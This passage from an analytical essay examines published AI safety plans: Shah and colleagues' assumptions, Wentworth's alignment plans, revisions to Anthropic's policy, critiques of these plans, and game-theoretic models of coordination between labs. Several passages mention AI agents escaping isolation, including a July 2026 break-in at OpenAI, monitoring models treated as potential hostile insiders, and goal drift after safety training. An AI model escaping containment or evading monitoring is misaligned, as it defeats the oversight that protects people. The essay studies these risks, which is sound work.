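The acceleration assumption is more precise. Shah and colleagues use an economic model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is research effort. The growth rate of A is proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles research effort, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress keeps accelerating if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

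For computer chess, the field with the best data, they cite an estimated ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency then slows progress by about 11 per cent, whereas a ratio of 1.2 would speed it up by about 15 per cent. The median estimates for several other fields were above 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, and any increase in the number of computers, which biases them downward.

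METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI, makes this assumption look prudent. The estimate doesn't establish a runaway, which would require the pace to keep rising because of its own gains. A single doubling could also occur with a ratio below 1, if AI had just taken over a large share of the work.

The plan relies most heavily on the assumption that AI capabilities will not leap suddenly. It can tolerate some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues cite research in which average scores across many tasks were predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold. That accuracy rules out a leap from failing nearly all the tasks to mastering them, but it leaves room for smaller, unwelcome jumps.

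The unpleasant surprises developers had in 2026 don't refute the assumption. OpenAI underestimated its agents' abilities before the July break-in, and Anthropic told investors that it had once recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But the assumption concerns how ability changes with computing power and research effort, not with time. Shah and colleagues count automated research as effort too, so even extremely fast progress could satisfy their definition. To refute the assumption, outsiders would need detailed figures on a company's research, like those Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

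The assumption can therefore be true without providing the benefit they hoped for, which was time to test the plan on each generation of models. Anthropic's slow laboratory trial in biology ran into this problem. Shah and colleagues partly foresaw it and expected AI to take on more and more of the safety work so that work could keep up. They also included what RAND would call a hedge. If training fails to produce a trustworthy model, the developer treats the model as a potentially hostile insider and restricts and monitors what it does. These restrictions limit the damage, but they do not give the developer a model that will try its best to make its successor safe, which the researchers think will eventually be essential.

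A sixth assumption, outside the numbered list, has the clearest indicator to watch. Shah and colleagues put off work on goal drift, the danger that a model might learn so much while reasoning that its aims change after safety training. They thought models were still far too weak at learning new skills on the spot. Their evidence included ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI because each one has to be worked out afresh.

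That evidence is now out of date. When the third version of ARC-AGI appeared in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals can drift, and the researchers had other reasons for thinking the danger remote, including limits on how much step-by-step reasoning current designs allow. Still, they had asked for continued monitoring of this ability so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible. But they named no score at which they would return to the problem, so a reader can't tell whether the plan is now due for revision.

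### A plan revised in public every year

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, has posted an account of his plan around the end of every year since 2021. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he hopes first to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction so that researchers can reliably interpret what happens inside an AI. They would then search the AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal and redirect its problem-solving towards that goal.

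The plan's goal changed. A commenter on *The Plan* (2022), that year's update, recalls that Wentworth had previously meant to aim the AI at human values, whereas the 2023 version leaves the target open until researchers can see which concepts the AI has. His immediate work changed as well. The main weakness in his mathematics had been that it handled approximation poorly, and he thought a result from late 2023 had basically solved this. During 2024 he turned to putting the theory into practice, which he expected would ultimately mean building a product and learning from its users. But he writes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that the overall strategy hasn't changed much over the past few years.

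Asking whether Wentworth kept this plan would make little sense, because he says he is "not really optimizing to make the plan happen". He imagines many routes to safe AI and works on obstacles that would block most of them, so his research could be valuable even if nobody followed the route he describes. Outsiders also have much less reason to depend on his plan than on a company's policy, since he has no frontier model to hold back.

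A plan like this still has to show some learning. One commenter told Wentworth that he didn't seem to be making much progress given how close he had said he was. A yearly update lets readers make that comparison, but the outline lists no result that would lead him to give up the approach. If the plan barely changes for several years, readers can't tell from the outline alone whether the evidence has supported it or nothing has really tested it.

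### What restrains a plan that its author can change

One objection is that a plan constrains nothing if its author can rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky replies that it took him a year to get the 2026 rewrite through. He wants some friction in revising a plan, but less than that. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, without making every change hard.

That year shows that the policy constrained the company to some extent, but not that it slowed the right changes, since Karnofsky thought the rewrite was badly needed. The four revisions that followed were smaller, and some made the rules stricter, but they also came much faster. An outsider therefore can't infer much from the difficulty of the rewrite about how difficult the next change will be.

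His answer is stronger on what happens between revisions. When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were sufficient. Karnofsky helped write it, and found that gathering the evidence in one place exposed the weakest parts of the case. Anthropic later used the report as the prototype for its Risk Reports. Since then, when colleagues have proposed weakening a classifier or exempting a customer, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

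This kind of pressure depends on people inside the company who care about the answer. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new policy forces Anthropic to write a good Risk Report or a demanding Roadmap, and that another company could adopt the same text and do very little. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' reports and that companies with weaker ones will feel pressure to improve. His approach therefore still needs a few firm commitments, because companies have to keep publishing on schedule and grading themselves against their original goals, even in a bad year.

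It also needs reasons that outsiders can check. Anthropic says it will try to avoid lowering a Roadmap goal simply because it couldn't carry the goal out. It postponed its study of extreme security practices to do other security work. That work may well have been a better use of staff time, but outsiders can't tell whether the company had good reason to postpone the study or just missed the deadline.

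## The view that published plans do harm

A published safety plan could leave the world worse off than no plan. Writing it may fix a company's attention on its early ideas. Publishing it may reassure people who never check whether the safeguards work, and may give rivals and legislators a low standard to copy. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Psychologists have run experiments on the effects of early ideas for fifty years, but the claims about reassurance and low standards depend mostly on case studies and on guesses about what would otherwise have happened.

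### Experiments on early ideas

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the number one starts from. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for their own estimates. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

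The same paper has an experiment closer to planning, because people started from their own unfinished work. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, respectively. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

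Anthropic's AI research threshold may contain an anchor of this kind. The company twice rewrote its description of what had to double but never changed the figure of two. But two may also be a sensible number. Unlike the wheel's random number, a company's first figure reflects some knowledge, so staying close to it isn't necessarily a mistake.

Design fixation is the equivalent for ideas. David Jansson and Steven Smith first demonstrated it experimentally in 1991. They asked people to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some participants also saw a deliberately flawed example, and they tended to copy its features even when told not to. The samples were small. An online outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), lists 31 final-year engineering students in one experiment, 16 of whom saw the example, and 13 professional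 engineers in another. Jansson and Smith concluded that the professionals were susceptible too.

People who teach design are little better at resisting the influence of an example. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (2010), gave 31 participants at a workshop for engineering academics 45 minutes to invent ways of shelling peanuts in places without electricity. Nine saw only the problem. Twelve also saw a poor solution, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but left them mixed with the nuts. Ten saw the press along with help, including analogies and a list of other energy sources. The twelve who saw the press without help produced fewer ideas than the nine who saw no example, and reused more of the press's features. The help seemed to reduce this effect but not remove it. Participants only partly noticed how much the example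 had influenced them.

But examples can also improve a design. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples explored fewer kinds of idea but produced more novel ones. Designs that copied more from the example also tended to be better. The benefits were greatest when people saw few, unusual examples. Whether a company should worry about copying an earlier safety plan therefore depends a good deal on that plan's quality.

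Frontier safety policies look alike. Most of the twelve that METR compared are built around capability thresholds. Companies may have fixated on Anthropic's policy, but the similarity could also come from the Seoul summit, where companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and say what they would do if they reached them. A company that kept this agreement would have produced a similar document even if it had never seen Anthropic's.

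### Sticking with a failing plan

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing choice because one made it oneself. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by having 240 business students play an executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw told some students that the chosen division had since done well and others that it had done badly, then asked them all to split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million on average.

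A published plan could easily have this effect, since its authors have publicly put their names to it. Anthropic's record mostly suggests otherwise. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies, yet he spent a year pushing to replace the central promise in Anthropic's. A critic could answer that he gave up a clause and kept the general approach, but going by the experiment, we would expect him to have defended the clause as well.

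None of these experiments resembles a company writing a safety policy. The participants worked alone for minutes on problems they had not met before, and had nothing to lose. AI companies have months, colleagues who disagree and test results that can prove them wrong, all of which should help. They also have money, careers and reputations at stake, which may make it harder to admit a mistake. Researchers on escalation have long known that experiments differ from real organisations in these ways. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (1989), Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two of the main remedies for escalation in a working organisation because the evidence for them came mainly from students. The laboratory results are a good reason to look for these errors in companies, but they can't show how large the errors are there.

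### What Anthropic's security rules may have crowded out

The best example from an AI company concerns security. Anthropic singled out the theft of model weights as a danger in its first policy and made a concerted effort to meet the resulting ASL-3 security standard. According to Karnofsky, the company concentrated on a handful of measures, above all limits on how much data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so such a limit makes them slow to steal.

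Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet and that it was good for Anthropic to build up its security staff. But he worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks and have little to do with weights in particular. It is no longer obvious to him that protecting weights should come first. He takes some of the blame, because he emphasised weight security before he understood how hard it is to keep out the strongest attackers.

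Karnofsky, who wanted the policy changed, offers this account as a worry, and he names no attack that succeeded because staff were busy elsewhere. Nor is it clear that anchoring was responsible. Staff may have known that routine work mattered and still have put the published standard first, because missing it could have stopped a release. Anchoring would call for fresh ideas about security, but if the standard itself was diverting people, the company needed a better target. Anthropic has since chosen one, and its Roadmap now includes a long list of general security improvements. Without the old standard, though, some of the security staff might never have been hired, so even in this case the plan may have done more good than harm.

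### Plans that reassure without protecting

The sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for plans that persuade people a danger is under control when nobody has good reason to think the plan would work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he argued that organisations produce them when they have to promise control over something they have little experience of. Planners then treat the unfamiliar danger as though it resembled a familiar one.

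One of his cases is the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The plant needed an evacuation plan, but the local county decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part. The power company wrote its own plan, which had its employees directing traffic and drew on experience of evacuations from natural disasters. Critics doubted that people would behave the same way when the danger was radiation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, far more people fled than the authorities had advised to leave.

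In an earlier study of Shoreham, Clarke and Perrow argued that organisations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves as well as to others. If managers believe their own plan, they have less reason to look for what is wrong with it, which may be why risky industries learn so little from planning. Shoreham's plan never faced a real test. According to Lochbaum's *Fission Stories #74* (2012), the plant took 22 years and more than $5 billion to build. Federal regulators licensed it in April 1989, six weeks after its owner agreed to hand it to the state for a dollar, and it never produced electricity.

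A plan can be detailed and still be a fantasy. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, described the evacuation plan for the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, which filled 38 thick binders. The planners had counted the cars at the beach, allowed for engines overheating in summer, and calculated how much traffic would slow as drivers looked at the accident. That work would be useful if the main assumptions were right, but it couldn't show that they were.

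Frontier safety policies meet the conditions Clarke describes, because companies write them for models nobody has built. Critics add that outsiders give companies credit for having a policy without reading it. Anyone can see whether a company has published one, but judging its contents takes days and some expertise. A company can therefore get most of the credit with a weak policy and has little reason to write a better one.

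When companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, a LessWrong commenter complained that hardly anyone paid attention to what existing policies required or whether companies followed them. According to the commenter, people simply said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. The commenter pointed to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o that month. OpenAI said it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework and found no more than medium risk, but it had not yet published the test results or the scorecard it had promised.

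*Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' response to a US government consultation, raised the related danger that companies, by appearing careful, might make regulation seem less urgent, and that officials might rely too heavily on them to regulate themselves. It still judged the early policies better than nothing, provided that they did not replace public policy. It gave no example of an official who had become complacent because of one. Legislators have since passed laws, which is evidence against the idea that the policies made them complacent, though nobody knows what those laws would have required if the companies had published nothing.

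The comparison with Shoreham is also weaker for some clauses than for others. Nobody could test the evacuation of Long Island, but Anthropic's classifiers run every day and the company pays outsiders to attack them. OpenAI's assumption that it could keep its agents isolated during tests was closer to a fantasy, as the July 2026 break-in showed. OpenAI did learn from the failure, but only after the harm was done. Readers can judge whether a safeguard is real by asking whether anyone has tried hard to defeat it under realistic conditions, but not by the length of the document.

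### A low ceiling for everyone else

Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards with European and international bodies, objected to the whole approach a month after Anthropic's first policy appeared. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he argued that other dangerous industries already had a better method of managing risk and that the new policies would displace it.

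In the method Campos describes, an organisation starts by deciding how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. The organisation then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces the risks until they fall within the limit. Afterwards it keeps monitoring them and reports to the people exposed.

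Frontier safety policies usually set a threshold at some ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, without stating how much risk remains below it. Campos's example is Anthropic's remark that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If the model proved able to survive, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. Campos also criticized METR's suggested escape clause, arguing that every company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals and so could use the clause to justify going ahead.

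He feared that companies would promote these policies as a model for regulation and that legislators would accept them, because they seemed to offer safety without slowing anything down.

Parts of this argument have good replies. By Campos's own account, no AI company had adopted the existing risk management frameworks, so the new policies can't have displaced much in practice. He also concedes that specialists from other industries consider the general international standards he cites extremely weak. The Federation of American Scientists agreed with him that companies should state how much risk they accept, but pointed out that nobody had a scientifically grounded way to measure catastrophic risk from AI. Campos answers that nuclear engineers were similarly ignorant in the 1970s and got better at estimating risk by doing it.

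Such estimates are hard to check, including the ones he gathered himself. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and several gave answers above 1 per cent, with some as high as 5. Anthropic has now run models under ASL-3 safeguards for about 18 months. Even if the true risk were 5 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 18 months would be 0.95^1.5, or about 93 per cent, so having survived is almost no evidence about who was right.

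Supporters of the policies disagreed with Campos mainly about politics. A commenter on his essay agreed that the policies were insufficient but expected that writing them into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators opportunities to act. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the approach, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation but could reduce risk in the meantime by making protective work urgent.

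Three years later, Campos looks right about the policies' ambition. He had asked for evidence, from any field, that a weak first version would become much stronger within five years. The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by what a model can do instead of by estimated risk, and most companies did. In July 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that Campos founded, scored company frameworks on 65 criteria, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic came first with 35 per cent, and both its score and Google DeepMind's had fallen since the previous October. SaferAI chose criteria that reflect Campos's view of good practice, so the low scores are only partly independent evidence for his argument. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks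 as legal deadlines approached, and that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

Anthropic has meanwhile adopted something close to one of Campos's remedies. He wanted companies to admit that their voluntary policies might not be enough, to set out separately what would be enough, and to promise to do it if all their large competitors did the same. Anthropic's policy includes industry-wide recommendations and commitments tied to competitors, but those commitments are narrower than the promise Campos proposed, and they replaced a stronger commitment.

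It is harder to say whether the policies lowered the standard for everyone else. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the new laws, so if companies do little, the laws will probably require little. For the same reason, a company could raise the standard by showing that a demanding safeguard is affordable, as Karnofsky had hoped. Campos's complaint therefore applies to weak plans, and to any company that presents a weak plan as sufficient.

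### Would private plans, or none, do less harm?

A company that accepted all these criticisms could keep its plan private or stop writing one. Neither would remove every harm.

| Harm | If the plan were private | If there were no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stick to early ideas | Remains inside the company, though rivals have nothing to copy | Less likely, but staff can also fixate on existing products and habits |
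| A named target crowds out better work | Probably weaker, since missing the target is less embarrassing | Gone, along with any extra effort the target produced |
| Outsiders feel safe without good reason | Remains if the company mentions that it has a plan | Mostly gone |
| Others copy a low standard | Mostly gone | Gone, but legislators have fewer tried safeguards to draw on |

Keeping plans secret would not prevent false reassurance, because a company could still say that it has a rigorous internal plan, and nobody could check. Campos could criticise Anthropic's use of "unlikely" only because Anthropic had published it. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute likewise need published documents to score. Publication can falsely reassure careless readers, but it also lets careful readers object, so its overall effect depends on how many careful readers there are and whether anyone listens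 to them.

Fixation comes from having one solution in view, so a private plan would cause it just as well as a published one. Companies can reduce fixation without giving up planning. In *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) worked with 12 teams of master's students on three of Jansson and Smith's problems and found that teaching the teams about fixation reduced it. Simple warnings have had mixed results. Linsey and colleagues cite one experiment in which instructions to avoid the example's faults cancelled its effect, and others in which telling people to avoid resembling an example made little difference to how much their work resembled it. Their own participants seemed to benefit from concrete alternatives. For a safety plan, that suggests asking a separate group to write a rival version before anyone sees the first draft.

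Several of the remaining harms come from treating a plan as settled. Staff keep working toward a target after they have begun to doubt it, and a rigid pledge can put pressure on the people who assess a model's risk. Calling the plan a living document is not enough to solve this. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, yet many readers took it as binding. A company can make it clearer that a clause may change by listing beside it the date of its next review and the evidence that would change it. But this makes the clause less useful to an engineer who is deciding whether to take a job and wants to know what the company will do regardless of what it learns.

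## Whether published plans help people and companies coordinate

People who see a safety plan as a promise and people who see it as a draft agree that it can help others coordinate, but they disagree about whether it must first bind the company that wrote it. It probably doesn't have to within a company, where one management can settle disputes. Between rivals, whether it must be binding depends on what each company stands to gain by going ahead alone.

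### Common knowledge inside a company

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters most for work that fails unless several people do their part. An engineer may put off a safeguard she thinks is important because she suspects another department will neglect its share and waste her effort.

Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks in chemistry and biology depended on several departments working together. Holden Karnofsky's account includes six jobs, from building the classifiers into products to deciding on exemptions for customers. If each job independently has an 80 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all six do is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent. If a shared goal raises the chance for each job to 95 per cent, the chance for all six rises to about 74 per cent.

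Karnofsky thinks most of the force of Anthropic's old policy came from common knowledge, and less from the threat that the company would have to stop training models. Staff knew the goal was public and leadership supported it, so anyone who endangered it met resistance and might have to answer to someone senior. He expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working on the goals in the new Roadmap even without the threat of a halt to training. His colleagues have debated whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments, and he considers the question open.

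A public goal coordinates people only if they understand it the same way. Anthropic's staff agreed that the ASL-3 security standard mattered but disagreed about whether it covered skilled insiders, so they were partly working towards different goals. Similarly, Karnofsky opposed keeping the old policy in force alongside the Roadmap because teams would have had two incompatible sets of priorities, and Anthropic would have had to tell them emphatically which to follow.

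None of this requires a binding plan, and it may not require a published one, since a firm instruction from the chief executive would also reach every department. Publication adds an audience that may notice if the company quietly drops the goal. Karnofsky's evidence comes from one company, whose policy he helped run, and it can't separate the effect of publication from that of the leadership's support.

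### A game with two companies

Rival companies have no common management to tell them what to do. Suppose two of them must each decide whether to hold back a powerful model until its safeguards are ready. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one company, counting both profit and safety. The other company faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
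| Company proceeds | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and proceeding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two-thirds.

A published plan can change this decision. If the company thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or proceed, holding back is worth 2 and proceeding 2.5, so it proceeds. If the rival then publishes a convincing plan, and the company now thinks it 80 per cent likely that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 3.2 and proceeding 2.8, so the company holds back. Nobody has to enforce the plan, because a company that is confident its rival will hold back does best by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

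Suppose instead that proceeding alone is worth 5 rather than 3, perhaps because the first company to release the model would capture most of the market. Proceeding is then worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies proceed and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. An unenforced plan would not change the outcome, because a company that fully believed its rival's plan would still proceed.

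Even in the stag hunt, a company has some reason to doubt what its rival publishes. A rival that has already decided to proceed gets 3 if the company holds back and only 2 if it doesn't, so that rival too would like to appear restrained. The company should therefore look for visible steps that would not be worthwhile for a bluffer. Compared with an open race, a successful bluff gains the rival 1 and joint restraint gains it 2. Safety work that lowers the rival's payoff by between 1 and 2 is thus worth doing if the rival means to hold back, but not if it is bluffing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a successful bluff gains 3, so a bluffer would accept a larger loss than an honest company would.

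### Which game AI companies are in

Karnofsky doesn't think the AI race in early 2026 was a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declines to name, would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, but he also says he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem, which suggests that some rivals would refuse even a joint pause. For example, a company that expects to overtake the leaders might value a joint pause at 1 and an open race at 2. It would have no reason to join a pause agreement with other companies, and only a government could make it stop.

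He also thinks a lone pause would have weakened Anthropic's case for regulation, because an offer of mutual restraint is most credible from the company most likely to win, and a company that has fallen behind has less to offer. Because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone could specify them in advance.

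Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety plan made cooperation harder, both between companies and with governments. He argues that when a company like Anthropic endorses the logic of a race, others become less willing to make sacrifices, and those who already wanted to race feel encouraged. He considers the defence that Anthropic restrained itself first so that others would follow, and was right to admit that nobody did. He replies that if that was the aim, Anthropic should have made its restraint clearly conditional from the start, which would have given the others more reason to join.

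Whether the rewrite did this damage depends on whether the companies were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a prominent company can help bring about a race by predicting one, because companies that believe the prediction become less confident that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the prediction does no harm, since every company was going to proceed anyway. The AI safety researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that voluntary commitments could plausibly have been small steps towards an international agreement in 2024, but no longer could by 2026.

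*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development on the morning of 12 September 2026. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed it within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed the same day. If they meant it, all four prefer a joint slowdown to an open race. That is evidence against Karnofsky's picture as applied to the largest companies, though he may have had others in mind. It doesn't show which of the two games they are in, because companies prefer joint restraint to an open race in both.

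They may not have meant it, since such statements are easy to make. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggests that a public show of restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they only wanted regulation that suited them. But a company could refuse and still sincerely want everyone to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, it will refuse to slow down alone, and in a stag hunt, it will refuse if it doubts that its rivals will slow down too.

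Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because any further slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Even if American companies trusted each other completely, they could therefore coordinate only a limited slowdown.

### What spread from company to company

The frontier safety policy itself spread quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, and nine more companies followed between the Seoul summit in May 2024 and December 2025. By then twenty companies had signed the Seoul agreement, so at least eight of them had still not published a policy. METR counted how many of the twelve published policies contained each element:

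| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| Provision for updates | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that aim to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Companies most readily adopted general provisions that any large business could accept. Fewer promised to halt development or to test their models in the way most likely to reveal problems. Protecting model weights is an exception, because almost every policy includes it even though it can be expensive. But the count records only whether a policy includes an element, and the wording varies widely. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached the company's critical threshold and Meta could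 not reduce the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

Commitments to pause regardless of what rivals do have not spread among the leading companies. METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's, but Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months later. Allowances for rivals' actions have spread more. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added or widened one between October 2024 and April 2025. The companies may have copied one another, or growing competition may have pushed all three the same way.

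GovAI worried in March 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, particularly on pausing releases. OpenAI has so far done the opposite. It slowed down in August and promised to extend its framework to training, but it has not yet published the new version.

The wide adoption of these policies is weak evidence about whether companies would hold back a model if their rivals did the same. A company loses little by publishing a policy when its rivals don't, so publishing is a much easier choice than holding back a model. Companies might therefore copy one another's policies and still race to build more powerful models.

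### The race to the top

Amodei believes one careful company can improve the whole industry, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He thinks competition for customers and press attention sometimes works the same way.

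In the two-company game, this would mean a reward for holding back. Suppose the reward adds 1 to a company's payoff, in recruits and goodwill, whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same, compared with two-thirds without the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reward of 1 is not quite enough to change the company's choice. A reward of 1.5 would make holding back the better choice if the rival were more than 50 per cent likely to do it too.

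Amodei's main evidence is what he has heard from recruits, and he doesn't name the practices that rivals copied. The spread of frontier safety policies also fits his theory, but the Seoul agreement would explain it at least as well. His clearest recent example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the industry. That recommendation is weaker evidence for his theory than a rival letting evaluators in would be.

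Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after it announced its November delay. A company that holds back alone may therefore lose less than the game assumes. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors had other news to consider, including rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. They may also have liked Amodei's proposals for regulation, or thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

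Amodei admits that his strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. A company could therefore raise its rivals' standards while leaving everyone less time to meet them. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much safer the copied practices make each model, which the number of companies that copied them doesn't show.

Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies, and he expected that text to improve their behaviour. He now expects a few companies with committed staff to do something useful, and the rest to feel pressure to match the parts outsiders can see. On this view, a good Risk Report that rivals can read influences them more than a demanding clause in a policy. But companies also have more reason to copy the visible parts of a good practice than the parts that make it effective.

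### Pledges that depend on rivals

In a conditional pledge, a company promises to hold back only if its rival does the same. The aim is to avoid the worst outcome in the game, in which the company holds back while its rival goes ahead.

In a prisoner's dilemma, such pledges could succeed where a plain promise fails, if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose both hold back, but each will proceed as soon as it catches the other cheating. Let d be the share of the race that passes before cheating is caught. A company that cheats gets 5 for that share and 2 for the rest, or 2 + 3d in total. Restraint is worth 4, so cheating is the worse choice if d is below two-thirds. This assumes that the benefits arrive evenly over the race. If a short lead could be decisive, as it might be once AI improves itself, even quick detection would come too late.

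The weak point of the conditional pledges that Anthropic adopted in version 3 is that it may be unable to tell whether their conditions are met. The pledges require Anthropic to delay models past its AI research threshold if it has a clear lead, or if every comparable competitor can argue strongly that its own risks are under control. Karnofsky thinks it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models, or even how capable their internal models are. He opposed a version under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were falling short, because this might force a costly pause that nobody thought wise. Anthropic therefore remains free to proceed when it lacks evidence that either condition is met.

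GovAI points out that this reverses Anthropic's starting position. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched companies following the old rule would both start with strong safeguards, and neither would have a reason to lower them. If they followed the new rule, both could proceed with weaker safeguards indefinitely without breaking a promise, each waiting for the other to strengthen its safeguards first. The clear-lead condition helps only when one company is far enough ahead to be able to delay.

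Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, if the cost is similar, is much less demanding. GovAI encourages other companies to make similar promises because it thinks this one supports a race to the top. Such promises could spread good safeguards that cost about the same as existing ones, but not restraint that would make a company lose its lead.

Karnofsky expects little good or harm from the conditional pledges. He sees them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, and says that properly solving the coordination problem would require a different kind of mechanism.

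### Who matched the delays of 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 tested whether one company's restraint would lead another to slow down, and at first it did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. A month later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's example may have influenced him, but so may the summer's escapes by AI agents and the growing political pressure.

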